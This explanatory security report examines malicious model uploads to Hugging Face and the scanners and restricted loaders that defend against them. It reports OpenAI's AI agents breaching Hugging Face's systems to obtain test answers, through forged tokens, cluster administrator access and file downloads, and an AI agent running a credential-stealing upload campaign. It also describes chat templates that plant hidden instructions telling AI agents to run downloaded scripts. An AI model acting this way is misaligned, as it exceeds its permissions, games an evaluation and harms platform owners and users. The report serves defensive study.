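OpenAI's later report also conflicts with Hugging Face's findings about the stolen signing key. Delinea reports that Hugging Face had seen the agents use forged tokens only to read their own private datasets. According to OpenAI, an agent used a forged token on 12 July to download a private 731-megabyte CyberGym file from another user's account. The file may well belong to one of the five datasets that Hugging Face listed, in which case the total is unaffected.

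The companies also describe the agents' administrator access differently. Hugging Face reports that the agents reached most of the clusters that accepted the broker's credential. OpenAI confirmed that the agents gained administrator-level access to one connected cluster and created a privileged pod in another. Each company presumably counted what it could establish from its own records.

OpenAI adds that the agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and got into its staff messaging platform. It also reports that the draft pull request triggered an automatic build, which ran a small program that contacted an outside address. noze, summarizing Hugging Face's review, says there were no unauthorized commits or branches. Both accounts can be true if the review considered only what remained, because the branch had been deleted by then. Still, it is more accurate to say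 that the change was not merged than that nothing was changed.

### Learning from a single breach

The July breach shows that an attacker can go from uploading a data file to controlling a hub's internal clusters in about half a day. The address allowlist worked as intended but was not enough, while the restrictions around the main database held.

In a 2024 demonstration against Hugging Face, Wiz used a malicious upload to reach the metadata service and then moved through a badly configured cluster. Two years later, OpenAI's agents followed much the same path from a different service. Whatever Hugging Face changed after Wiz's warning, it had not blocked the dataset workers from reaching the metadata service. A company that fixes such a flaw in one service should check for it in every other service that opens uploaded files.

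The breach is weak evidence of how often such attacks happen, and it does not show how much each weakness contributed. Without the HDF5 file read, the agents would still have had the template injection, though they might have taken longer to find it without the worker's source code. If the storage driver's permissions had been narrower, the agents might have found another way to control a node, or they might have been stuck. Somebody would have to repeat the attack with one weakness repaired at a time to find out how much each one mattered.

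A claim that an intruder didn't do something is only as reliable as the logs behind it. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that the absence of bulk copying in the network records doesn't mean that nothing left the company. At the end of July, noze noted that no independent forensic report had confirmed the victim's account. The security company CrowdStrike has since checked OpenAI's key findings, but OpenAI hired it to do so.

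The intruders were also unusual, so the limited damage is weak evidence that Hugging Face's defences would have contained a criminal with the same access. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes their techniques as mundane and says the novelty was that agents combined them without supervision. The agents were noisy, often repeated finished work and made little consistent effort to hide. Their goal was to get test answers, which selling customers' data or putting malicious code into popular models would not have helped them do.

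## Scans of live hubs: how many malicious uploads have been found

Several teams have searched a hub for malicious files to estimate how often people upload them. Their results range from about 1.5 to about 13,000 repositories per million, mostly because the teams counted different things.

### The first counts, in 2024

In early 2024, JFrog found roughly 100 models on Hugging Face that performed hidden, unwanted actions when loaded. Hugging Face had detected none of them. Most appeared to be harmless proofs of concept from researchers or curious users, according to an Ars Technica article reposted by l33tdawg (2024). JFrog considered ten of them "truly malicious" because loading them compromised the user's security.

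Later that year, Zhao and colleagues published the first systematic study. They searched a hub mirror belonging to Ant Group, a financial technology company. Their detector found 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset loading scripts among more than 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets, or about 129 per million models and 51 per million datasets.

Malicious code is hard to count because ordinary code uses the same functions. A legitimate loading script, for example, has to connect to the internet to download data. The detector therefore first extracts the code from the files and looks for risky functions, such as those that run commands or read a computer's settings. It then applies taint analysis, which follows data through a program. This helps distinguish a script that reads the computer's settings to find its download folder from one that sends them to an outside address and is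 probably stealing them. Finally, the detector compares the code with known patterns of malicious behaviour.

Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, tried to measure how many models an attacker could exploit and how many were already malicious. They collected the metadata of 555,755 model repositories in March 2024 and analysed the 4,023 most downloaded. To show that a format was unsafe, they inserted their own code into models that used it. A successful test means that an attacker could alter a copy of the model and republish it, but not that anyone has. They concluded that the hub hosts "a wide range of potentially vulnerable models".

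Casey and colleagues report a 98% confidence level and a 2% margin of error for their sample, but these figures make sense only for a random sample, and theirs consisted of the most popular repositories. An anonymous attacker's new upload usually starts with few downloads, so their sample would probably miss it. The results apply to the most used files, which are arguably more important, but they can't give a rate of malicious files for the whole hub.

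The two academic teams also disagreed about which formats are dangerous. Casey and colleagues list ONNX and NumPy files as unsafe, while Zhao and colleagues consider both safe from code injection. Two teams counting "models in unsafe formats" can therefore get very different totals from the same files.

### Flags and confirmed malware

By far the largest figure comes from Protect AI, a security company that scans models in partnership with Hugging Face. It had examined more than four million models by May 2026 and reported about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them, according to The Next Web (2026). That is roughly 1.3% of the models, or 13,000 per million. (Four million is more than the number of public models on the hub six months later, so the total may include deleted models or several versions of the same one.)

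The number is weak evidence that the problem of malicious models "has scaled", although The Next Web cites it to show this. An unsafe or suspicious issue is one an attacker could use, and many legitimate models contain such issues, including the popular flair model. The number of flags also rises as more models are uploaded and the scanner gains new rules, even if the number of attackers stays the same.

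### The scan of 26 November 2026

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face in the broadest published search for confirmed malware. He found five malicious repositories, all with GGUF models, from two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid. The repositories' download counters had reached 2,428 by the following day.

The scan examined files without running them. It parsed 572,184 chat templates, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Düzgün's method also looks for extra data at the end of GGUF files. A scanner can calculate from the header where the weights should end, and programs that run the model never read past that point, which makes it a good place to hide data.

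Five malicious repositories among 3,273,389 is a rate of about one in 655,000. But only 226,310 of the hub's repositories contain a GGUF file, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026), so the rate among GGUF repositories is about one in 45,000. The GGUF rate is more relevant to people who run models on a home computer.

Neither rate is stable, because the five repositories came from only two accounts. The three from timdedid held copies of the same model. If that user had uploaded ten copies instead of three, the count would have more than doubled without any new attack.

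An audit called *Canary* found many more malicious templates, 24 among about 185,000 GGUF models on Hugging Face. That is about 13 per 100,000, six times the November rate. The number of models suggests that the audit took place earlier, so some of the 24 may have disappeared before November. The audit looked for templates that change a model's output under certain conditions, for example by adding hidden instructions or suppressing some content. This definition could include a template that makes a model praise a product, which would be dishonest but wouldn't put anyone's passwords at risk. The audit reported no false positives, though that depends on how it distinguished malicious templates from odd ones.

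| Search | Covered | Looked for | Found | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Group's mirror, 2024 | 705,000 models | Malicious code in pickle-type files and Keras layers | 91 models | 129 |
| Ant Group's mirror, 2024 | 176,000 datasets | Malicious loading scripts | 9 scripts | 51 |
| Protect AI, up to May 2026 | Over 4 million models | Unsafe or suspicious content | 51,700 models | 13,000 |
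| Audit of GGUF templates | 185,000 GGUF models | Templates that manipulate answers | 24 templates | 130 |
| 26 November 2026 | 3,273,389 model repositories | Poisoned templates and data hidden after the weights | 5 repositories | 1.5 |

The rates in the first and last rows, 129 and 1.5 per million, aren't comparable because the scans looked for different threats. The 2024 detector didn't examine GGUF files, so it would have missed all five of the November models. A search for poisoned templates and hidden data would have missed a malicious pickle.

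### Why five is a minimum

A search for poisoned templates and extra data doesn't cover every place in a model's weights where malware can be hidden. Düzgün cites 2021 research in which a team hid malware in the weights themselves by making tiny changes to the numbers.

The scan also covered only what was online that day. Two days earlier, Hugging Face had disabled 13 repositories belonging to the AI agent that JFrog caught, so the count excludes them, along with everything the hub had removed earlier in the year.

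A one-day scan can miss most of the malicious repositories published in a year if the hub removes them quickly. Suppose attackers publish ten every week and the hub removes each one after two days. On an average day about three would be online (10 × 2/7), although attackers would have published 520 over the year. A one-day scan would give about the same count if three malicious repositories had been online since January. To work out the yearly total, researchers would need to scan repeatedly or get the hub's removal records.

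Timing also affected what a scan could find in the Mir2k account. The account uploaded its two models on 22 and 24 November with clean chat templates, and replaced these with poisoned ones only on 26 November, the day of the scan. A scan that checked only for poisoned templates would have passed both models a day earlier, even though the malware was already in their files.

The scans also leave out private repositories. This matters little to people who download models, since they can't see a stranger's private files, but a private upload can still be used to attack the platform. In 2024, Wiz used a private model to break into Hugging Face's servers, and a scan of public repositories would not have found that model.

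### What the uploads of 2026 did

On 27 March 2026, somebody uploaded a malicious file to Hugging Face disguised as a model from Qwen2, a Chinese family of language models. The file opened a reverse shell to a rented Amazon server in Singapore. According to the finder's report, *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, he notified Hugging Face and Amazon on 30 March, and Hugging Face then removed the model.

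In a campaign that came to light in May, an account named Open-OSS published an imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model with a nearly identical description. The one important difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a program in it, so the attack didn't need a flaw in any format or loader. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) explains that the program first faked a model training run, then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it without opening a window. The attacker could therefore change the attack without touching the repository.

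On Windows, this installed a program that stole saved passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and Discord accounts. On Linux and macOS, the command failed. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account, all uploaded on 24 April, with nearly the same program. Several were named after popular or eagerly awaited models, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The AI agent's campaign of 24 November relied mainly on remote code, but its first model, a fake version of Meta's Llama, also contained two malicious pickle files and a chat template designed to break out of the template engine, as backups. ThreatRoundup notes that PyTorch 2.6 and later block those pickle files by default, and that the sandbox in Transformers blocks the template. A server that renders templates without a sandbox would still have been vulnerable.

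Both of the agent's models searched the settings of the server that loaded them for passwords and keys, then saved what they found to the attacker's own Hugging Face repository. To a network monitor, the theft would have looked like an ordinary upload to the hub. The second model also searched for folders and databases that suggest the target was a particular model-serving company. Of the 13 repositories that Hugging Face disabled, two were these fake models, nine were malformed test files, and two appear from their names to have been for stolen data. A count of "malicious repositories" could therefore defensibly be either two or 13.

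Mir2k hid a complete Windows program after the weights in its two GGUF models, compressing it in one of them. The program was a remote access trojan, which gives an attacker control of the computer. It could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes, watch through the webcam and mine cryptocurrency on the idle machine. Loading the model didn't start the program. The altered template instructed the model to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language, and a user who ran that line would extract the program from the model file and launch it. Mir2k couldn't have hidden the program this way in a safetensors file, because the safetensors loader rejects files with extra data at the end.

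Faisal reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners didn't flag the files. Hugging Face's own antivirus scan may never have covered them. KIberblick points out that the scan checks only files under 2 GB, according to the company's documentation, and one of the models has nine billion weights, which would take up 4.5 GB even at four bits each.

The timdedid models targeted AI agents. If the user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a fake system instruction for an agent to download a script and run it in a hidden window. Düzgün couldn't retrieve the script, so it isn't known what it did. The attack could work only if the model obeyed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands.

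| Upload | Route | What had to happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Fake Qwen2, March | Code in a disguised model | Somebody loaded the model |
| Fake Privacy Filter, May | A program with a copied description | Somebody ran the program by hand |
| AI agent's first model, November | Repository code, pickle files and a template | Somebody loaded it with remote code allowed, or with an unprotected loader |
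| AI agent's second model, November | Repository code | Somebody loaded it with remote code allowed |
| Mir2k, November | A hidden program and a template | Somebody ran a command from the model's answer |
| timdedid, November | A template | An AI agent obeyed and ran a command |

Attackers also use the hub without trying to get anyone to load a model. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, April 2026) describes a malicious JavaScript package whose operator stored malware on Hugging Face and had begun saving stolen data in private datasets there. None of the model scans would have counted this campaign, and avoiding suspicious models does not protect users from it.

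### Downloads are not infections

The fake Privacy Filter showed about 244,000 downloads, or nearly four a second, and 667 likes within 18 hours, which put it at the top of Hugging Face's trending list. HiddenLayer considers the numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that fit one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. The attacker probably faked the popularity to win trust, so the download count is a poor measure of how many people were at risk. HiddenLayer watched the malware send stolen data from a test computer but doesn't identify any real victims.

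The title of Düzgün's report refers to more than 2,400 "victims", though he acknowledges in the text that these are downloads. KIberblick criticizes the headline and notes that nobody knows how many computers were infected. Mir2k's models account for 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads, and they could infect a computer only if a Windows user downloaded the file, ran the model and then executed a strange command at the top of its answer. Anyone who downloaded a model before 26 November had the trojan on their disk but not the template that would have prompted them to start it.

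Düzgün and Faisal both treat 2,428 as an upper limit on the number of people affected. This is reasonable for direct downloads from Hugging Face up to 27 November, but it leaves out later downloads and other sources. Faisal reports that a check on 28 November found a total of 2,807, though some of the 379 extra downloads may well have come from researchers who had read about the models. The copy on Ollama had another 173 downloads by 29 November, and a company that keeps its own mirror can pass one download on to many employees.

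The evidence about victims is clearest for the AI agent's campaign, because any stolen data would have gone to repositories that investigators could inspect. They found only data from the agent's own test, and both places where later thefts would have appeared were empty.

Code labeled "malicious" also doesn't always come from an attacker. A researcher who wants to prove that a hub accepts dangerous files may upload a model that connects to the researcher's own server, and a detector will reasonably flag it. JFrog judged that about nine in ten of its 2024 finds were probably experiments of this kind. That share can't be applied to the 91 models from the Ant Group study, because the two teams searched differently, but the 91 may well include some experiments too. The uploads of May and November 2026 are hard to explain as experiments, because a researcher wouldn't need to steal cryptocurrency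 wallets or fake hundreds of likes to prove that a hub accepts dangerous files.

### Have attackers changed their methods?

The malicious uploads in the 2024 studies mostly caused harm when a program loaded them. The nullifAI models, which ReversingLabs found on Hugging Face, also used pickle. In the best-documented cases of 2026, the attacker usually persuaded a person or an AI agent to run something instead, or relied on a user who had allowed remote code.

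There are good reasons to expect such a change. Current versions of PyTorch block most dangerous pickles, and Hugging Face's `datasets` library no longer runs loading scripts. Many more people now run GGUF models at home, often with agents that can execute commands. The AI agent's campaign is consistent with this change, since its first model included pickle files and its second did not.

GGUF shows how the meaning of a "safe" format has changed. Zhao and colleagues classed it as secure in 2024 because they knew of no way for a GGUF file to inject code. All five of the models found in November 2026 were GGUF files, and loading them still ran no malicious code. The attackers instead used poisoned templates to attack through the models' answers. Pillar Security had already demonstrated a poisoned template in July 2025. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* describes an early post on the subject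 as worrying because practitioners could see so little of the instructions their models received, not because it had revealed widespread attacks. Düzgün believes his findings are the first reported cases of the method being used in real attacks on Hugging Face.

Still, the evidence for a shift away from pickle is thin. Researchers in 2024 searched for and found malicious pickle files, Keras layers and dataset scripts, while the November scan searched for and found templates and hidden data. The other 2026 cases are ones that security companies or individuals noticed and chose to publish, and they are more likely to publish an unusual attack than another malicious pickle. Attackers may have abandoned pickle, or they may still be uploading it at the old rate while the hub removes it without announcing it.

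Nearly all of these cases involved impersonation. The uploads used the names of Qwen, OpenAI, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek, and Mir2k had reserved twelve empty repositories with names such as `Qwen4-27B`, apparently to have something to offer when people started searching for those models. An attacker can combine a familiar name with any of the technical routes, so blocking one route doesn't make the name less useful.

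## Controlled tests of malware scanners and restricted loaders

Controlled tests can show how many malicious files a scanner misses, which scans of live hubs can't. They also cover restricted loaders, which open a file but rebuild only approved kinds of object. Most of these tests have used pickle files.

### How a pickle scanner works

A pickle file names the outside functions it calls, so a scanner can usually list them without running the file. Hugging Face's scanner does this with Python's `pickletools` module and then checks the names against its lists.

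ModelScan, an open-source program from Protect AI, mainly uses a denylist. It flags names that its developers consider dangerous and passes the rest. Fickling, from the security company Trail of Bits, uses an allowlist and flags every name that isn't on it. Picklescan, the open-source program behind Hugging Face's scan, uses both lists and leaves names on neither for the user to judge.

| Function in the file | What it does | Denylist | Allowlist | Both lists |
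|---|---|---|---|---|
| `collections.OrderedDict` | Creates a standard container, often used for weights | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| `os.system` | Runs an operating-system command | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| `birdsong.Layer` | Builds a layer in an imaginary research library | Passes | Flagged | Left to the user |

Most errors come from unlisted names such as `birdsong.Layer`. A denylist will pass an unlisted function even if it is dangerous, and an allowlist will flag it even if it is harmless.

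A few tools check behaviour instead of names. ModelTracer, which Casey and colleagues built for their 2024 study, loads the model and monitors the resulting system calls. It needs a sandbox because any malicious code in the file will run.

### The scanners on Hugging Face and other hubs

Hugging Face added its pickle scan because the antivirus program ClamAV doesn't cover pickle attacks. Hugging Face also uses Protect AI's Guardian, which looks for attacks in pickle, Keras and other formats. Guardian benefits from reports by researchers in Protect AI's bounty programme.

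Hugging Face notes that code inside model weights isn't always malicious, so JFrog's scanner analyses any code it finds in a model to see whether that code is malicious. JFrog says this removed 96% of false positives, but the experiments described below didn't measure that figure.

In October 2025, VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from many antivirus programs, announced that its results would appear on the hub too (VirusTotal, 2025). Cisco, which maintains ClamAV, has agreed to scan every public file uploaded there.

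Other hubs seem to do less scanning. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports that the Chinese hub OpenCSG uses a closed-source scanner called Gentel, while ModelScope and GitHub have no scanner made for models. When the researchers uploaded malicious test models to OpenCSG, Gentel didn't scan them.

Hugging Face says its pickle scan is "not 100% foolproof" and that it maintains the lists of safe and unsafe functions on a best-effort basis.

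### nullifAI: a damaged file that still ran

In early 2025, ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face that contained a reverse shell. The hub had not marked either one as unsafe. ReversingLabs published the case in February under the name nullifAI.

The files were PyTorch models compressed in the 7z format instead of the usual ZIP, and ReversingLabs thinks this is probably why Picklescan didn't flag them. The pickle inside was also damaged, with the malicious instructions at the start and the break soon after them.

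To test the effect of the damage alone, ReversingLabs made a harmless pickle that created a small text file, and a copy with a one-byte error near the end. Picklescan gave the expected warning about the intact pickle, but for the damaged copy it reported an error and no dangerous function. When Python loaded the damaged copy, it created the text file before stopping with an error.

Python runs pickle instructions in order, so in a broken file it still runs the ones that come before the error. Picklescan checked that the whole file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, so it never looked for them in these broken files. Hugging Face removed both models within 24 hours of the report and changed Picklescan to look for threats in broken files.

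The two models probably did little harm. PyTorch's normal loading function can't open a 7z file, so a victim would have had to unpack the model first. ReversingLabs also thought the uploads looked like someone testing a method. But the same weakness would have affected any damaged pickle, including one in an ordinary PyTorch archive.

### How much else scanners missed

Scanners can fail because their lists are incomplete or because they read a file differently from the loader. In 2025, Liu and colleagues tested four scanners for both problems: Picklescan, ModelScan, Hugging Face's online scan and Protect AI's online scanner.

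The researchers tested how well the scanners read files, using the 22 ways they had found for a model file to reach Python's pickle loader. For each one they built a model that called `os.system`, which any pickle scanner should recognize, so a miss meant the scanner had failed to unpack the file properly. All four scanners missed 19 of the 22. Protect AI's scanner did best, but it handled only three, and not all of those completely. The researchers also found nine kinds of malformed file that made scanning code stop with an error, much as in the nullifAI case. Seven of these got past all four scanners.

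To test the lists, Liu and colleagues searched Python's built-in modules and three popular libraries for functions that pass their input on to something dangerous. They used a program to trace the flow of data through each function, then had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, try to write a working demonstration. This process, with some additions by hand, produced 133 functions. About half could run any code an attacker chose, and most of the others could read or write files. Protect AI's scanner missed 89% of the 133, and the other three scanners missed nearly all of them.

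These figures show how incomplete the lists were. They don't mean that 89% of real malicious uploads would get through, because the researchers deliberately looked for unusual functions, and many real attackers use the usual ones.

In response, Protect AI upgraded its scanner and paid the team $6,000. Keras closed one of the loading routes in version 3.9.0, while the developers of TorchServe, a program for serving PyTorch models, considered theirs an intended feature. Nvidia fixed one route in NeMo but put off fixing another for a year, saying it couldn't do so "without rendering the application unusable".

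Some of the gaps remained a year later. In a July 2026 study, Pradhan and colleagues tested newer scanners on 57 of the functions. Picklescan recognized seven, and ModelScan recognized none.

### Repairs to Picklescan

Vulnerability databases list both kinds of failure in Picklescan:

| Flaw | What went wrong | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| PYSEC-2026-1788 | A counting error made it overlook part of a function's name | 0.0.27 |
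| CVE-2025-10155 | It trusted a misleading file extension | 0.0.31 |
| CVE-2025-10156 | It mishandled errors in an archive | 0.0.31 |
| CVE-2025-10157 | It recognized a dangerous package but not the modules inside it | 0.0.31 |
| CVE-2026-53874 | It missed a dangerous call hidden inside another | 1.0.1 |
| GHSA-97f8-7cmv-76j2 | A file could mislead its check for PyTorch models | 1.0.3 |
| CVE-2026-3490 | The denylist lacked a function that can look up any other | 1.0.4 |
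| CVE-2026-53873 | The denylist lacked a function that can run code | 1.0.4 |

The counting error also affected ModelScan and Hugging Face's online scan, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1788*. The error matches one that Liu and colleagues describe.

JFrog found the three flaws that PickleScan 0.0.31 fixed. Its *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025), published in December, calls them zero-days, meaning flaws that attackers could use before a fix exists. But the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) had published the file-extension flaw in September, and it lists only versions up to 0.0.30 as affected. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PickleScan Vulnerabilities Expose AI Model Supply Chains* gives all three a severity of 9.3, while GitLab rates the archive flaw 7.5.

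CVE-2026-3490 best shows the weakness of a denylist. According to ReleaseAlert's *CVE-2026-3490*, Picklescan didn't block a standard Python function that finds other functions by name, so an attacker could use that one function to reach everything the denylist was supposed to forbid. AhnLab's *Picklescan Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-53873)* recommends installing version 1.0.4 or later, which also fixes this flaw.

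### When an approved name leads to other code

Scanners that check names rely on each name referring to the code the scanners' developers expected. Pradhan and colleagues tested this assumption with 3,000 malicious models, made by inserting code into popular harmless ones. A third of the models called a function from an extra Python package, and a third called one from a Python file supplied with the model. The rest called a standard function that is on most allowlists, but only after the victim had installed a package that replaced that function with a malicious version.

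Picklescan and ModelScan flagged none of the 3,000 malicious models. Fickling flagged them all, but it also flagged 2,834 of 3,000 harmless models, so its warnings barely distinguished the two groups. ModelTracer did best, catching 2,681 malicious models with no false alarms.

The team also uploaded examples to Hugging Face. The hub's pickle scan marked the functions from the extra package and the separate file as suspicious because it didn't recognize them. None of the hub's five scanners flagged the replaced function.

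The victim must do more for these attacks to work than for an ordinary malicious pickle. Anyone who installs a malicious package has already let its author run code, with or without a model. Model pages sometimes include instructions to install packages, but Pradhan and colleagues found only 31 `requirements.txt` files, which usually list the packages to install, among the 3,000 most liked text-generation repositories. The number of models also overstates the variety of the test, since each third of the collection used only 20 different pieces of malicious code.

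### Judging a function by how the file uses it

Some functions have both harmless and dangerous uses. YOLO models, which detect objects in images, often use `getattr`, a standard Python function that fetches part of an object by name. A YOLO model may use it to fetch the method that runs the network, but an attacker could use it to fetch something dangerous. ModelScan, Picklescan and Fickling flag YOLO models even when their use of `getattr` is harmless.

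*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that tries to tell these uses apart. DITTO lets the normal machine-learning library open and unpack the file exactly as it would for a user. When the library is about to run the pickle, DITTO takes over and works through the instructions itself. If the pickle calls a function outside a short allowlist, DITTO doesn't run it, but records the function, its arguments and what the file does with the result.

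A large model can produce thousands of such records, so DITTO discards the routine ones and passes the rest to a language model to check for signs of an attack. For one malicious model, DITTO reduced 258 records to two. The file imported a function that evaluates text as code, then called it on text the attacker had written.

Qin and colleagues tested DITTO three times on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. It caught all 92 malicious models each time and wrongly flagged an average of seven harmless ones (0.7%). Picklescan wrongly flagged 28.7% of the harmless models it could read, and Fickling flagged 99.5%. Fickling's figure may be unfair, because its default allowlist permits only a few built-in functions, and Kellas and colleagues mention that it also has lists for particular machine-learning libraries.

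Picklescan's official miss rate in this test was zero, but the rate counts only files it could read. Picklescan, ModelScan and Fickling all failed to open any of the seven malicious models from Liu and colleagues' work on loading routes, so a user would have received no warning about their contents.

DITTO's results depend heavily on its language model, which is DeepSeek-V4-Flash by default. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 malicious models, while with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it made no mistakes. An attacker could also put text in a file to persuade the language model that the file is safe. The team tried this once and DITTO still caught the attack, but a single attempt is weak evidence. About two-thirds of the test files came from the study the team had used to work out what a better scanner would need, so DITTO may do less well on unfamiliar files.

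### PyTorch's `weights_only` mode

If a scanner wrongly passes a malicious file, there may be nothing else to stop the file from running code. PyTorch's `weights_only` mode restricts every file, without checking whether it is malicious. It replaces the normal unpickler with one that can use only a short allowlist of functions, mostly for rebuilding tensors and common containers. If a file references any other function, loading stops with an error before that function runs. PyTorch added the mode in version 1.13 and made it the default in version 2.6.

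CVE-2025-32434, a serious flaw published in April 2025, let a malicious file run code in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier even if the user had followed the standard advice to turn on `weights_only`. Version 2.6.0 fixed it.

Pradhan and colleagues overlook this earlier flaw when they describe their replaced-function attack as the first they know of to get past `weights_only`. The mode let through 961 of their 1,000 models of that type, but all of those required the victim to install the tampered package first. It refused all 2,000 of their other models. An attacker might also try to do harm by combining functions on the allowlist, though Qin and colleagues know of no such attack on PyTorch's list.

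The main drawback of PyTorch's `weights_only` mode is that it also blocks harmless models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories whose models were available only in pickle format. In 219 of them, or 15.4%, at least one model used a function that `weights_only` forbids. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads a month. Only 36 functions caused all the refusals, and many came from well-known libraries such as NumPy and Transformers. Users can add functions to the allowlist, but they have to work out for themselves which ones are safe.

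Many library developers avoid the problem by turning off PyTorch's restricted loading mode. The language library flair does this in its own loading function, and Liu and colleagues found that NeMo did the same. Nvidia may have changed this since, because Unit 42 wrote in January 2026 that PyTorch's allowlist should protect NeMo's weights. Someone with the latest version of PyTorch may therefore be loading pickles without restrictions through another library and not know it.

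### PickleBall: a separate allowlist for each library

An allowlist that suits flair would leave out things YOLO needs and permit things it doesn't need. Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to generate a suitable allowlist, which they call a policy, from each library's source code.

The user gives PickleBall the source code and the name of the class that the model should belong to. PickleBall starts with that class and follows it to every other class that a saved model could contain. In the imaginary library described earlier, a `Model` contains a `Tensor`, and a `Tensor` restores itself by calling a function that reads weights from a file:

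| Class examined | What PickleBall finds | What it adds to the policy |
|---|---|---|
| `Model` | No `__reduce__` method, and an attribute of type `Tensor` | The file may import `Model` |
| `Tensor` | A `__reduce__` method that returns `read_weights_to_tensor` | The file may import and call `read_weights_to_tensor` |

The function's only argument is a file name, so the analysis can stop there. If a class has no `__reduce__` method, PickleBall also examines its subclasses, because a saved model might contain an instance of a subclass instead. The policy does not include `os.system` because nothing in `Model` or `Tensor` requires it.

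PickleBall's policy has one list of what a file may import and a much shorter list of functions it may call. For flair, it permits 1,186 imports and 62 calls. The flair models in the test used 34 of those imports and six of those calls.

PickleBall enforces the policy by replacing Python's pickle module when the model loads. It blocks calls to any function that isn't on the permitted list and prevents a file from disguising one function as another by renaming it.

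PickleBall is more lenient with imports. If a file imports something that isn't in the policy, PickleBall substitutes a dummy object and continues, raising an error only if something tries to use the dummy. This helps because Python lets programs attach almost anything to an object while they run, so an analysis of the source code will miss some legitimate contents. For example, a flair model may include training notes that aren't needed to use it, and the model still works with the dummy in place.

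Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and on their 84 malicious files. PickleBall refused every malicious file under every library's policy. It loaded 201 of the harmless models (79.8%), and these gave the same results as when loaded normally. The `weights_only` mode also refused all 84 malicious files but loaded only 157 harmless models (62.3%).

Both percentages depend on which libraries were tested. The `weights_only` mode loaded every model from twelve of the libraries and none of the 95 models from the other four. PickleBall loaded 46 of those 95, including 17 of the 18 flair models. It loaded only 19 of the 63 YOLO models, mainly because their files use inconsistent names for the same classes. It also failed on two speech models that `weights_only` could load, because those models opened another pickle while running.

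PickleBall is fast enough to use. It took 9 to 30 seconds to write a policy, which is necessary only when the library changes, and enforcing the policy typically added less than 2% to the time spent reading the pickle. That comparison used Python's slower version of pickle, so users of the normal version might notice a longer delay. The researchers had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand before the analysis worked. Pradhan and colleagues left PickleBall out of their experiment because someone has to specify each model's library and class, which would be impractical across a hub with millions of models.

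### Why the same tool gets different scores

The table shows the percentage of malicious files each tool caught or refused, then the percentage of harmless files it wrongly flagged or refused. The figures from Qin and colleagues cover only files the tool could read.

| Tool | Kellas and colleagues | Pradhan and colleagues | Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 89% / 6% | 0% / 0% | 92% / 5% |
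| Picklescan | – | 0% / 0% | 100% / 29% |
| Fickling | – | 100% / 94% | 99% / 99.5% |
| ModelTracer | 52% / 0% | 89% / 0% | – |
| `weights_only` | 100% / 38% | 68% / 2% | – |
| PickleBall | 100% / 20% | – | – |
| DITTO | – | – | 100% / 0.7% |

Picklescan detected every malicious file it could read in Qin and colleagues' test, but none in Pradhan and colleagues' test. Most of the malicious files that Qin and colleagues used were ones that scanners had originally found on Hugging Face, so it isn't surprising that a scanner recognized them. Pradhan and colleagues designed their files to avoid scanners' blocklists.

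ModelTracer's score varies for a different reason. It responds to only four kinds of request to the operating system, such as starting a program or opening a network connection. It therefore missed the files in Kellas and colleagues' collection that only read or wrote data. Most of the later team's malicious code ran commands or made connections, which ModelTracer does respond to.

The choice of harmless files affects the results just as much. The `weights_only` mode refused 38% of harmless files in one test but only 2% in the test by Pradhan and colleagues, because they used popular text-generation models, which seldom need unusual functions. They also checked that Hugging Face's scanners hadn't marked these models as unsafe. Picklescan and ModelScan are closely related to two of those scanners, so this check partly explains why they flagged none of the harmless files.

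Labels can also be wrong. Qin and colleagues re-examined the 84 files labeled malicious in the PickleBall study and concluded that one was harmless.

None of these percentages gives the chance of catching the next malicious upload. Even if live attackers' files resembled the 84 in the PickleBall test, zero misses in 84 would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3.5%, at the 95% confidence level. Live attackers can also adapt by running the open-source scanners before uploading anything, or by uploading a trial file to Hugging Face to see whether its scanners flag it. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes a malicious pickle that the company uploaded to a test repository on Hugging Face, where no scanner detected it.

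The tests also say little about attacks that don't use pickle, such as the poisoned GGUF templates of November 2026.

### Most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Suppose a hub scans 226,310 repositories and five of them are malicious, as in Düzgün's count of GGUF repositories. Suppose also that its scanner catches 99% of malicious files and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. No scanner in the table did that well on both measures.

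True alarms: 5 × 0.99 ≈ 5

False alarms: 226,305 × 0.001 ≈ 226

The scanner classifies 99.9% of the files correctly, but only about one in 47 of its alarms is real. With DITTO's false-alarm rate of 0.7%, there would be about 1,584 false alarms, and with Picklescan's rate of 28.7%, about 65,000. For half the alarms to be real, the scanner could wrongly flag only about one in 45,000 harmless files.

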